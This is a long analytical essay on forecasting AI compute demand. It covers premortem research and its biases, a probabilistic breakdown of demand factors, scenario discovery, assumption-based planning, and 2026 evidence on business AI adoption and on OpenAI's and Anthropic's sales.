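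Another small experiment separated the effect of imagining failure from that of imagining the future. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan to handle a possible security breach by giving students five days to change their email passwords. One group imagined that the plan had completely failed, another that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the group that imagined failure than in the other two, a large difference by the usual standards of psychology (0.81 standard deviations). The students who imagined success did not differ significantly from the control group.

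In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did the premortem alone and people who worked in groups. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference, but the result gives some support for planners working through a premortem alone before calling a meeting.

The largest studies are less encouraging about what people do after a premortem. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. In the first study, 937 people predicted basketball playoff results; in the second, 708 made fantasy football predictions; and in the third, 615 set themselves a health goal. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. Some participants imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Others explained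 an imagined success, explained an outcome that the instructions did not call good or bad, or did nothing.

The premortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were also no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results, such as researching further or changing their predictions.

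These participants worked alone on their own predictions, so Gandhi and colleagues did not test whether a premortem encourages a reluctant colleague to speak up, which is its main purpose in Klein's account. The tendency to blame outside causes is still a concern for a company, because planners explaining a shortfall in demand may list recessions and regulators but leave out their own sales forecast. The leader could ask everyone for at least one cause that the company could have prevented. Outside causes are useful for the forecast itself, since a recession reduces demand regardless of who is to blame.

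Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Just before Anthropic's growth exceeded its plan in early 2026, a premortem on ordering too much compute would probably have made its planners less confident in an order that turned out to be too small.

### Better plans and better forecasts

A premortem might improve a plan without improving anyone's estimate of how likely the plan is to fail, so evidence about the quality of plans needs to be considered separately from evidence about the accuracy of estimates.

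The evidence that premortems improve plans is modest but encouraging. *Premortem light* (2016) reports an experiment in which 48 members of Michigan Tech's officer training corps worked through six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the rest, so differences in ability between teams could not explain the result. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall. The researchers' later analysis of 52 cadets also found fewer fouls with no extra planning or execution time.

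Feedback comes within minutes in a field challenge but takes a year or more for a compute buyer. A semester is a little closer to the buyer's wait. Dickinson reports that in a 2017 study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford of 187 undergraduates in six classes, teams that held a premortem became better at seeing one another's perspectives and acted early to improve their results.

Language models also seem to plan better when they look for failures in advance. *SIMMER* (2026) tested a prompt called counterfactual foresight, which makes a model run through a structured set of checks before it writes a plan. Across 100 tasks, the prompt reduced failures in GPT-5.4's plans by an average of 1.48 per plan. Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 per plan, from an average of 0.55. Unlike a premortem, the checks come before the plan exists, but both aim to find hidden problems while they are still easy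 to fix.

The experiments with people measured reasons, confidence and performance, but none reported whether a premortem made people's probability forecasts more accurate. The direct tests used language models, which can answer the same question under dozens of different instructions.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024 to four models from that year. They compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. In the premortem prompt, they asked the model to imagine that it was one year later and the event had definitely happened, and to explain why. They then asked it to explain why the event had definitely not happened.

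The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and the models averaged about 0.21 to 0.23. The premortem prompt improved the score by 0.008, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77 after correcting for the number of prompts). In a simpler analysis the gain was 0.013, which was statistically significant only before the same correction. The premortem combined with another scenario prompt scored slightly worse than the plain request.

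The largest gains came from two prompts about how often similar events had happened in the past, one of which was "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" Even these gains could have been chance in the main analysis, but they remained significant after correction in the simpler one. This fits the old forecasting advice to start with the historical frequency and then adjust for the details.

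The test conditions did not favor the premortem. Many of the questions were about short-term changes, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, which leave little story to tell. The prompt also asked the models to look back from a year ahead on questions that would be settled within weeks. The models are now two years old, so a current model with a longer-range question might benefit more.

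*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, bears on whether a list made in advance contains the right reasons. It defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's separate forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. The researchers asked models to name the cruxes before forecasting. They then had the models forecast each event many times, and compared pairs of forecasts to find where they actually disagreed. The events were 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts each, and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 each. One of the 11 prompts for the Metaculus questions was a premortem.

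To compare the two lists, the researchers grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and counted the groups containing items from both lists. The share was 13 percent for the basketball games and 40 percent for Metaculus, compared with 39 and 71 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The cruxes that models predicted mostly differed from those that divided their forecasts. In the bankruptcy question about Frontier Airlines, for example, a model predicted that the crux would be whether the airline kept enough cash, while one point on which the forecasts differed was a bankruptcy-risk score calculated from its accounts.

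Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so the predicted ones might still include the few that matter most. On Metaculus, the models also named their cruxes without seeing the web searches behind the forecasts, which put them at a disadvantage. On the basketball games, they read all the same reports, but the gap remained. The finding is about models, and people may be better at naming their own cruxes. A planning team could still use the method with little effort. After the premortem, several people would each write a full forecast of compute demand on their own, and the team would look for the assumptions on which the forecasts differ, some of which may not be on the premortem list.

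### Explaining a failure makes it seem likelier

The main objection to premortems comes from research that predates them. When people explain how an imagined event could happen, they start to think it is more likely. Psychologists call this explanation bias.

Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz published the first clear demonstration that explaining an event makes it seem more likely in 1977. They had people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a patient might later do a particular thing, such as commit suicide. Those who had explained the event rated it as more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Hirt and Markman review the experiments that followed in *Multiple Explanation* (1995). These found the same bias in judgments about elections, sporting events and people's own future performance. In one experiment, people were still more confident in a theory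 a week after they had been asked to explain it.

Derek Koehler proposed a reason for this in a 1991 review. To explain an event, people temporarily assume it is true. They then search for evidence and interpret it under that assumption, and find that it fits fairly well. They do not consider how well the same evidence would fit a different outcome.

A premortem asks people to do this. The leader tells them to treat the failure as certain, which helps them think of reasons but also makes the failure seem likelier. The fall in confidence that Veinott, Klein and Wiggins measured may therefore be explanation bias, usefully countering people's usual optimism. It would happen even if the plan were sound. After an hour spent explaining why the company needed less than 3 gigawatts, a team may feel that the chance of this is closer to 30 percent than to 10, even if nobody has said anything new.

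Sometimes the higher figure is justified. If the others learn from the chip engineer that new software will double the work each chip can do, they should change their estimates. But learning something new can feel the same as merely dwelling on a possibility.

One remedy is to have people explain more than one outcome. Earlier experiments had shown that explaining the opposite outcome reduces the bias. Hirt and Markman tested why this works and whether the second outcome has to be the opposite. In two of their three experiments, explaining any second outcome worked. They concluded that explaining a second outcome makes people realize the future is less predictable than they had thought and consider further possibilities on their own. In the third experiment, it mattered whether people considered the second outcome plausible. A compute planner who explains the shortfall and then an absurd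 surge to 3,000 gigawatts will probably benefit little.

Klein has since moved in this direction. He teaches a ShadowBox Training course, *The Power of Pre-mortems*, which includes a "Double-Barreled" version that balances the risks of a plan against the risks of doing nothing. This version suits compute, where ordering too little is also dangerous. In the example, the second statement could be that on June 30, 2028, the company needs 20 gigawatts and has only 10. In the illustrative cone, the chance of needing at least 20 gigawatts is about one in four.

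The number of reasons people are asked for also matters. In *Integrating Temporal Biases* (2004), Sanna and Schwarz had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing in a real exam. The effect depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. In a related 2002 experiment, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently made the actual outcome seem more inevitable, apparently because people found it hard to think of ten and concluded that there weren't many. A leader who demands a dozen reasons from everyone could therefore leave the team more confident in the plan. Klein's version has no quota, so people can stop when they run out of reasons.

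Explaining many outcomes can also lead forecasters to overestimate how likely each one is. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the prompt study, described experiments in which specialists worked through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. As they considered each scenario in detail, they gave it a higher probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts Tetlock calls foxes, who were generally the better forecasters but could imagine almost any scenario coming true once they had thought about it.

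Tetlock's result is compatible with Hirt and Markman's. Explaining a second outcome corrects the bias toward the first, but someone who rates each scenario separately can still overrate all of them. A planning team can guard against this by requiring each person's probabilities to total 100 percent. Before the session, each person privately writes down the chances that the company will need less than 3 gigawatts (a shortfall), between 3 and 20, and more than 20 (a surge). They do it again after explaining both the shortfall and the surge. If someone's figure for the shortfall has risen from 10 percent to 30, the leader can ask which fact changed their mind.

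## Testing the causes with thought experiments and calculation

A premortem gives a planner a list of reasons why demand might fall short. The list doesn't show how much compute each reason would remove, or whether the reasons are large enough to leave a company that ordered 10 gigawatts needing less than 3. To find out, the planner has to connect the reasons to the quantities that make up demand.

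### From a list to a model

Demand for inference is the product of three factors:

inference demand = users × work per user × compute per unit of work

A unit of work can be any task the planner is able to count, such as fixing a software bug. Suppose 20 million users each give a model 100 tasks a day, and each task takes 36 watt-hours, roughly what a laptop uses in an hour. That comes to 72 gigawatt-hours a day, or 3 gigawatts if the chips run evenly around the clock. Training and research come on top:

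total demand = inference + training + research

Suppose the company in the premortem example plans to use 3 of its 10 gigawatts for inference and 7 for training and research. This split is close to Anthropic's in the first half of 2026.

Most of the reasons on the list now correspond to a factor. If the salesperson's largest customer leaves, the company has fewer users. The chip engineer's software halves the compute per unit of work. Slow diffusion means fewer users and less work from each, while a plateau in model capability limits work per user and weakens the case for training. The finance analyst's complaint that the forecast extended three unusually good months doesn't belong to any factor. It means the planned figures were too high from the start, so the planner should lower the median.

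The addition also shows a weakness in the list. If every customer left but the company continued its research as planned, it would still need 7 gigawatts. To need less than 3, it would also have to cut training and research, because it could no longer afford them or no longer expected much from them. Krishna Rao's minimum for model development applied to a shortage of chips, and he did not say whether it would hold if sales fell.

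### Three thought experiments

A planner can explore the model by changing one thing and working out what follows. Patrick O'Shaughnessy asked Rao what would happen if Anthropic's capacity doubled overnight or grew tenfold. According to Sozai's transcript, Rao said the company was short of compute for all its uses and would deploy the extra very rapidly, probably in about the same proportions as before. He said this would have been harder a year or two earlier, especially with a mixture of chips, because each type has its own quirks. He did not give a separate answer for a tenfold increase.

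Rao's answer shows that in May 2026 supply was limiting Anthropic's use of compute, and that its engineers could handle more. But O'Shaughnessy's hypothetical chips were free, and if Anthropic divided them as it did its existing ones, most would do work that brings in no revenue for months. O'Shaughnessy also asked about tomorrow, while a buyer has to plan for a date 18 months away. A harder question would be whether Anthropic would sign today for twice its planned June 2028 capacity, at the market price, and pay even if the capacity went unused.

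Suppose that models stop improving today. Demand for inference might not fall at first, because customers are still learning to use what the models can already do. Users and work per user could keep growing for a year or more, even as the company loses much of its reason to pay for larger training runs. A planner who watched only customer use could therefore miss the change. Customers whose products depend on better models would be affected sooner. Rao said that when customers want something a model can't yet do, Anthropic usually tells them to build their product anyway, because the model will improve. If it didn't, those products wouldn't create the demand they otherwise would have.

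Even if the company ended all training and research, it would still need 3 gigawatts if customer use met the plan. A plateau would make the premortem statement true only if it also reduced customer use. The thought experiment doesn't address how anyone would recognize a plateau. After one disappointing model, a company might spend more on training in the hope that the next run would do better.

In another thought experiment, every task suddenly needs a tenth of the compute. If users and their work stay the same, inference falls from 3 gigawatts to 0.3. The saving could extend to training, because much of it now consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Rao described this as inference with a reward attached, so more efficient inference also reduces the compute it needs. If all training and research needed a tenth of the compute and the company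 did no more of it, total demand would be 1 gigawatt. This cause can therefore take the company below 3 gigawatts even if it keeps all its customers.

The calculation assumes the amount of work stays fixed, which is unlikely after such a change because lower prices can lead to extra use (rebound). Work would have to rise tenfold to keep inference compute at its previous level. A company that alone had the discovery could hold its prices and keep the savings. If every rival had it too, competition could push prices down nearly as much as costs had fallen, leaving the company with far less revenue per task and the same rent on its chips.

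### Which factor explains the low end

These thought experiments each change one factor by a large amount, with no probability attached. A calculation that varies all the factors at once can show what usually causes a low outcome.

Taking logarithms turns the product of the three inference factors into a sum. Assume that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σᵢ for factor i, and that the factors are independent. Their variances then add up, so the standard deviation of log demand is

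σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

Let z be the number of standard deviations between the median and the outcome of interest, which is −1.28 for the 10th percentile. Log demand at that point is zσ away from its median. On average, each factor contributes to this shift in proportion to its share of the variance, σᵢ²/σ². Multiplying the two gives

average shift in log factor i = z·σᵢ²/σ

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 for users, 0.7 for work per user and 0.6 for compute per unit of work. Then σ is 1.05, and the 10th percentile of inference demand is 0.26 times the median.

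| Factor | Standard deviation of its logarithm | Typical level when demand is at its 10th percentile | Chance of a level that low or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.5 | 0.74 of median | 27% |
| Work per user | 0.7 | 0.55 of median | 20% |
| Compute per unit of work | 0.6 | 0.64 of median | 23% |
| Inference demand | 1.05 | 0.26 of median | 10% |

Moderate falls in all the factors together cut demand by about three-quarters. Each factor has at least a one-in-five chance of falling that far. A single factor is much less likely to fall far enough to cause the same cut alone, with the others at their medians. The chance is about 1 in 36 for work per user, 1 in 80 for compute per unit of work and 1 in 280 for users.

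People in a premortem may write about a single dramatic failure because it makes a more interesting story than three mild disappointments, so the leader could also ask for combinations of smaller failures. The table also shows that more information would help most on work per user, which contributes 45 percent of the variance. Learning how much work existing customers will hand over would therefore help this planner more than a better count of users.

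The levels in the table are averages over many possible outcomes. At the 10th percentile of demand, work per user is between 0.33 and 0.93 times its median in about two-thirds of cases, and the other factors offset this variation.

A planner who sets every factor to its own 10th percentile gets a much lower figure, 0.10 of the median. If the factors are independent, the chance of demand that low is only about 1 in 70, so using this figure as the low end would make the cone far too wide.

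At the typical levels in the table, inference needs about 0.8 gigawatts instead of 3, and the company sells 41 percent as much work as planned. If prices hold and the company cuts training and research in proportion to sales, those need 2.8 gigawatts instead of 7. The total is then 3.6 gigawatts, still above the figure in the premortem statement.

### Adding a rare event

The finding that ordinary shortfalls explain the low end follows partly from the choice of a bell curve, which makes large single failures rare. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance of an event, such as a rival's breakthrough that draws away most of the customers, that cuts inference demand by 80 percent from whatever it would otherwise have been.

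The chance of ending below 0.26 of the original median rises from 10 to 15 percent, and the 10th percentile falls to 0.19. The disaster has happened in about 48 percent of the outcomes below this new level, and the rest are ordinary shortfalls.

When the event happens, other factors still keep demand just above the lowest tenth about half the time. Assuming that a disaster always leads to the bottom of the cone would overstate its effect.

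The 10 percent chance is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. The event accounts for 27 percent of the lowest tenth of outcomes if its chance is 5 percent, and about 75 percent if its chance is 20 percent. A planning team that can't choose between these chances therefore can't say whether ordinary shortfalls or the event matters more. It can still calculate the 10th percentile for both, which is 0.22 of the original median at 5 percent and 0.14 at 20 percent, and check whether it would place the same order in either case.

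### Causes that happen together

The factors are unlikely to be independent. In a recession, fewer firms sign up, and those that do hand over less work. A correlation of ρ between two factors adds 2ρσᵢσⱼ to the variance of log demand. A correlation of 0.5 between users and work per user raises σ from 1.05 to 1.20 and lowers the 10th percentile, excluding the rare event, from 0.26 of the median to 0.21. If all three factors were perfectly correlated, the 10th percentile would be 0.10 of the median, the same figure a planner gets by setting each factor to its own 10th percentile.

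A shared cause widens the cone because a good result in one factor no longer makes up for a bad one in another. So a planner should ask what single cause could produce several items on a premortem list. "Fewer new customers" and "smaller contracts" may look like two risks when both result from the same recession.

Some links between factors narrow the cone. According to Rao, the same research team makes new Claude models both more capable and cheaper to run. If its research stalled, customers would find fewer new uses, but each task would keep needing as much compute as before. Rebound also pushes the two factors in opposite directions, since work tends to rise when compute per task falls. With a correlation of −0.5 between work per user and compute per unit of work, and no other correlation, the 10th percentile rises from 0.26 to 0.35.

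Measuring these correlations would take a long record of the factors rising and falling, but AI companies have had only a few years of rapid growth. So planners have to choose the correlations largely by judgment, as they do the standard deviations.

### Scenario discovery

The formula works only for a simple product of factors. A more realistic model might include contracts, price cuts, delays and a research budget that depends on revenue, and nobody could solve it by hand. Scenario discovery identifies the conditions that lead such a model to a bad result. Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, developed it in the early 2000s, according to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026).

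The analyst chooses a range for each uncertain input, runs the model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations, and then marks the runs with the outcome of interest, such as a need for less than 3 gigawatts. A search algorithm looks for a "box," a set of limits on a few inputs that contains most of the marked runs and not many others. In his slides for *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant (2009) calls such a box a scenario, meaning a set of conditions in which a plan does badly. The analyst finds this kind of scenario after running the model instead of writing it beforehand.

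Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert demonstrated the method in 2010 on a proposal for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know under what conditions this would cost too much. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) lists the nine uncertain inputs, which include the biofuel yield per ton of plant material (80 to 100 gallons) and the supply of cheap biomass (450 to 1,000 million tons). Bryant and Lempert ran an existing economic model 882 times and marked 89 of the runs as too expensive.

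The search algorithm starts with a box that holds all the runs. It tries removing a thin slice from the top or bottom of each input's range, keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of marked runs in the box, and repeats. This produces a series of shrinking boxes, and the analyst picks one by weighing coverage, density and ease of interpretation. Coverage is the share of all marked runs that fall inside the box, density is the share of runs inside the box that are marked, and a box is easier to interpret if it limits fewer inputs. Shrinking the box usually raises density but lowers coverage.

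EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, repeats the search on Bryant and Lempert's data, with small numerical differences from the original. The chosen box limits only three of the nine inputs: cheap biomass is below 756 million tons, extra biomass costs more than $150 a ton, and drivers hardly reduce their fuel use when prices rise. Of the 95 runs in the box, 68 are marked, a density of 72 percent. Those 68 are 76 percent of all marked runs, which is the box's coverage. The algorithm could not find a good second box for the other 21 marked runs.

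A premortem might well have produced "biomass is scarce" as a reason, but it would have been less likely to show that scarcity raises costs mainly when two other conditions also hold, or that the analyst could explain most of the expensive runs without the other six inputs. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen point out that many scenario methods cut a long list of uncertainties to a few before examining the consequences, and so miss surprising combinations. Scenario discovery runs all the inputs through the model before narrowing the list.

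Boxes work less well for the three-factor compute model. With the rare event left out, a box containing the outcomes where work per user is below 0.55 of its median covers about two-thirds of the low end, but only a third of the outcomes in the box are low. Also requiring compute per unit of work to be below its median raises density to about 55 percent and lowers coverage to about the same figure. A box fits the low end poorly because a severe shortfall in one factor can have the same effect as mild shortfalls in the others, so the boundary runs diagonally across the inputs. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that can make slanted cuts, and it did not outperform the established ones.

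The usual search also has trouble with events that either happen or don't, such as a new law. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found that it tends to cut out a whole category, even when this discards many marked runs. They correct for this by dividing the gain from each cut by the number of runs it removes. In a model of the European energy system with 46 uncertain inputs, the correction gave boxes with better coverage and density. A compute planner who mixes growth rates with possible laws should use the corrected version.

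The method can't make up for badly chosen ranges. Analysts normally spread the runs evenly over each range, however likely the values are, so a density of 72 percent doesn't mean a 72 percent chance of failure. If a compute planner allows compute per task to fall by no more than half, no run will include a tenfold fall, so the search can't find it. The premortem can help, because an engineer who writes down an extreme possibility gives the planner a reason to widen the range.

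### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes an older RAND method that needs no simulation and starts with the assumptions a plan already depends on. RAND developed it for the US Army, whose plans looked up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War was ending.

Planners list the assumptions whose failure would force significant changes to the plan, then pick out those that a plausible event could break within the planning period. For each of these, they define signposts that would show it weakening, shaping actions that make its failure less likely, and hedging actions that prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls these assumptions "load-bearing" and "vulnerable."

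Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, 15 stated and eight unstated. They later judged four assumptions vulnerable. One unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective. To find unstated assumptions, they suggest looking at each choice in a plan and asking what the world would have to be like for it to make sense.

The compute buyer plans to use 7 of its 10 gigawatts for training and research. This makes sense only if large amounts of research compute will still improve models in 2028. People at the company may be so used to this assumption that they don't think to include it in a premortem. They are more likely to notice it if they start from the plan.

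Premortems and assumption-based planning overlap at the hedging step, where planners imagine that an assumption has failed and work out how they would respond. Dewar and colleagues write that this step "ascribes certainty to a failure that is only plausible." A premortem does the same, so both methods can make a failure seem likelier than it is. But assumption-based planning also helps planners decide when to act, which a list of reasons for failure doesn't do. If they will have enough warning to respond after an assumption starts to fail, they can wait. Otherwise they should consider acting now. A company with an 18-month lead time that expects only six months' warning of slow adoption can't wait, so it has to negotiate an option or a right to cancel before it signs.

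Dewar and colleagues give an example from Shell, whose planners considered a future in which cheap Soviet gas undercut a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. Shell worked to reduce the platform's cost and declined to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. This is a single success, chosen by people who recommend the method. They acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful.

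Assumption-based planning avoids false precision by leaving out probabilities, but it still relies on people's judgment of what is plausible. If they count too few events as plausible, they miss the one that matters, and if they count nearly all of them, they end up with more hedges than the company can afford. The method also gives no way to decide how much a hedge is worth. For the compute buyer, the right price for an option on 3 gigawatts depends on how likely the company is to need them. To estimate that, the company has to either go back to a model with invented inputs or find evidence about each cause.

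## Slow adoption and lost customers

Slow diffusion is easier to find evidence about than the other causes Krishna Rao named, because government statisticians, banks and payment companies all track which firms use AI. But a company with disappointing sales can't tell from its own accounts whether customers are adopting AI slowly or taking their work to a rival. The difference matters to anyone forecasting compute demand, because work that moves to a rival still needs chips.

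### How adoption could stall while models improve

Before a firm can hand important work to a model, its engineers have to connect the model to the firm's data and software, and its experts have to check that the results are good enough. According to the Observer contributor's article on the timing of Anthropic's capacity, the experts assemble real tasks with agreed standards for an acceptable answer, and people independent of the project then validate the system. Projects often stall at validation because the people qualified to do it already have demanding jobs. Many of the contributor's clients run only a handful of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). They mostly use AI for basic work that older models can already do, so a better model does little for them.

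Firms are also responsible for their models' mistakes. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for a mistake by its website's chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but a regulated firm may need longer to test and approve a replacement. Frequent releases can therefore make adoption more work.

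Habits also change slowly. Klement on Investing's *High hopes* summarizes a survey, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), of more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives reported using AI tools for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and only 7 percent reported more than five hours.

Many firms try AI without adopting it throughout the business. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its training program for small businesses. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), the share using AI had risen from 56 percent in 2024 to 86 percent, but only 18 percent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

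Budgets can limit AI use even among enthusiastic customers. Newcomer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ Starts to Fade as Companies Eye Agentic Coding Costs* reports that Salesforce's first token budget for coding agents was far too small, and that technology companies began asking what they were getting for the money. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its AI budget for 2026. More capable agents can make this problem worse because they write more text and call more tools for the same job.

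Price can also keep customers from using the best model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* describes how slowly businesses adopted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, considered it the best model on the market. A month after its release, the model made up only 6 percent of the tokens Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay. One month of data is limited evidence for that conclusion, since a firm that takes several months to validate a model could not yet have adopted it.

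### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about 20 percent to nearly 90 percent. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the estimates differ because researchers study different groups and define use differently. The lowest figure comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Kharazian (2026) gives Ramp's latest figure in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

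| Survey or index | Sample | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, to May 3, 2026 | Representative sample of US businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| Ramp, October 2026 | US businesses that pay through Ramp, more than 85,000 | A payment for an AI product that month | 56.8% |
| NBER, to January 2026 | More than 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm uses AI | 69% |
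| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 graduates of its small-business program | The business uses AI | 86% |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure is low partly because most American firms are tiny. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 percent used AI. The many technology companies among Ramp's customers raise its figure, but that figure leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out.

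The Census and Ramp adoption figures both rose slowly in 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the Census figure was 22 percent by late August, within the 20 to 23 percent that firms had predicted earlier in the year. Ramp's figure rose by one percentage point or less a month from August to October. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian wrote that "it feels like we're at the top of the S-curve," meaning that growth would have to come from heavier use rather than new customers.

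Compute demand depends far more on how heavily firms use AI than on how many firms use it. Kharazian found that 1 percent of the businesses on Ramp account for 80 percent of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, firms in the top 10 percent spent $801, and firms in the top 1 percent spent about $10,200. If the other 99 percent of firms doubled their spending, the total would rise by only 20 percent, and the top 1 percent could cancel that increase by cutting their spending by a quarter. Most of these heavy spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so a drop in venture funding could lead many of them to cut spending at once.

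Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, which shows AI spreading beyond programming. But Kharazian expects support teams to choose cheaper and faster models, which would limit the compute this growth requires.

Ramp also looked for agents that work without people. Agents that ran evenly around the clock would use a seventh of the week's tokens, or 14 percent, on Sunday. Kharazian (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. He concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. A reader replied that customers' requests also arrive mostly on weekdays, so an agent that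 handled them on its own would show the same pattern.

Agents can also do a lot of work during office hours. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens a day in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, while humans used 1.4 trillion. But if a person has to start each job, working hours limit how much work each user can give to agents.

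### Signs of strong demand

Slow adoption has misled forecasters before. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen to 11 percent, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy." Ramp's index barely moved between August and October. Within months, Anthropic's revenue had tripled in a single quarter. A planner who cut orders because of the pause would have made the spring shortage worse.

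Chip prices in 2026 also suggested a shortage rather than a lack of customers. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Ramp's customers used more tokens through August and September even though their spending hardly grew. OpenAI said its run-rate revenue rose more than 70 percent in the third quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

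Some demand exists only because companies sell below cost. SpaceX's Grok Bot, an agent with its own computer in the cloud, grew from fewer than 100,000 daily users in early September to more than 600,000 by late October. Elon Musk then wrote that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue." A planner who counts all of this use as compute demand assumes that someone will keep covering the losses.

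### OpenAI's missed targets

In late April 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business sales. ChatGPT had also fallen short of its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, while Google's Gemini grew more popular that year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told colleagues that the company might not be able to afford its future compute if sales didn't grow fast enough, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026). By then OpenAI had cut its planned compute spending through 2030 from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion.

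OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait," but its statements did not rebut the specific claims, as The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* points out. Friar and chief executive Sam Altman said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can," according to City AM's *The AI bubble has a name*.

It is also unclear how serious the misses were. Gene Munster, an analyst whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI, pointed out that the Journal did not report whether the company had missed its ordinary projections or more ambitious stretch targets, or by how much. A company that misses a stretch target can still be in the upper half of its scenario cone. Roytburg (2026), in *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*, quotes Munster as saying that OpenAI's revenue was probably still doubling each year.

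OpenAI kept many of the customers who began paying Anthropic. In October 2026, 40.6 percent of businesses on Ramp paid OpenAI, the same share as a year earlier, while the share paying Anthropic had risen from 16.6 to 44.8 percent. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) found that the heaviest spenders buy from several AI companies. A firm can therefore move most of its work to a rival and still count as a customer of its old supplier.

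### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's own growth then slowed sharply. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, attributes much of the slowdown to the models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Fable had data-retention issues that Anthropic discusses in its prospectus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

Others blamed the summer holidays. Kharazian at first thought they might explain part of the fall in spending among Ramp's heaviest users, but rejected this in October because customers had used more tokens while their spending stalled. He attributed most of the slowdown to falling prices. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 percent in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

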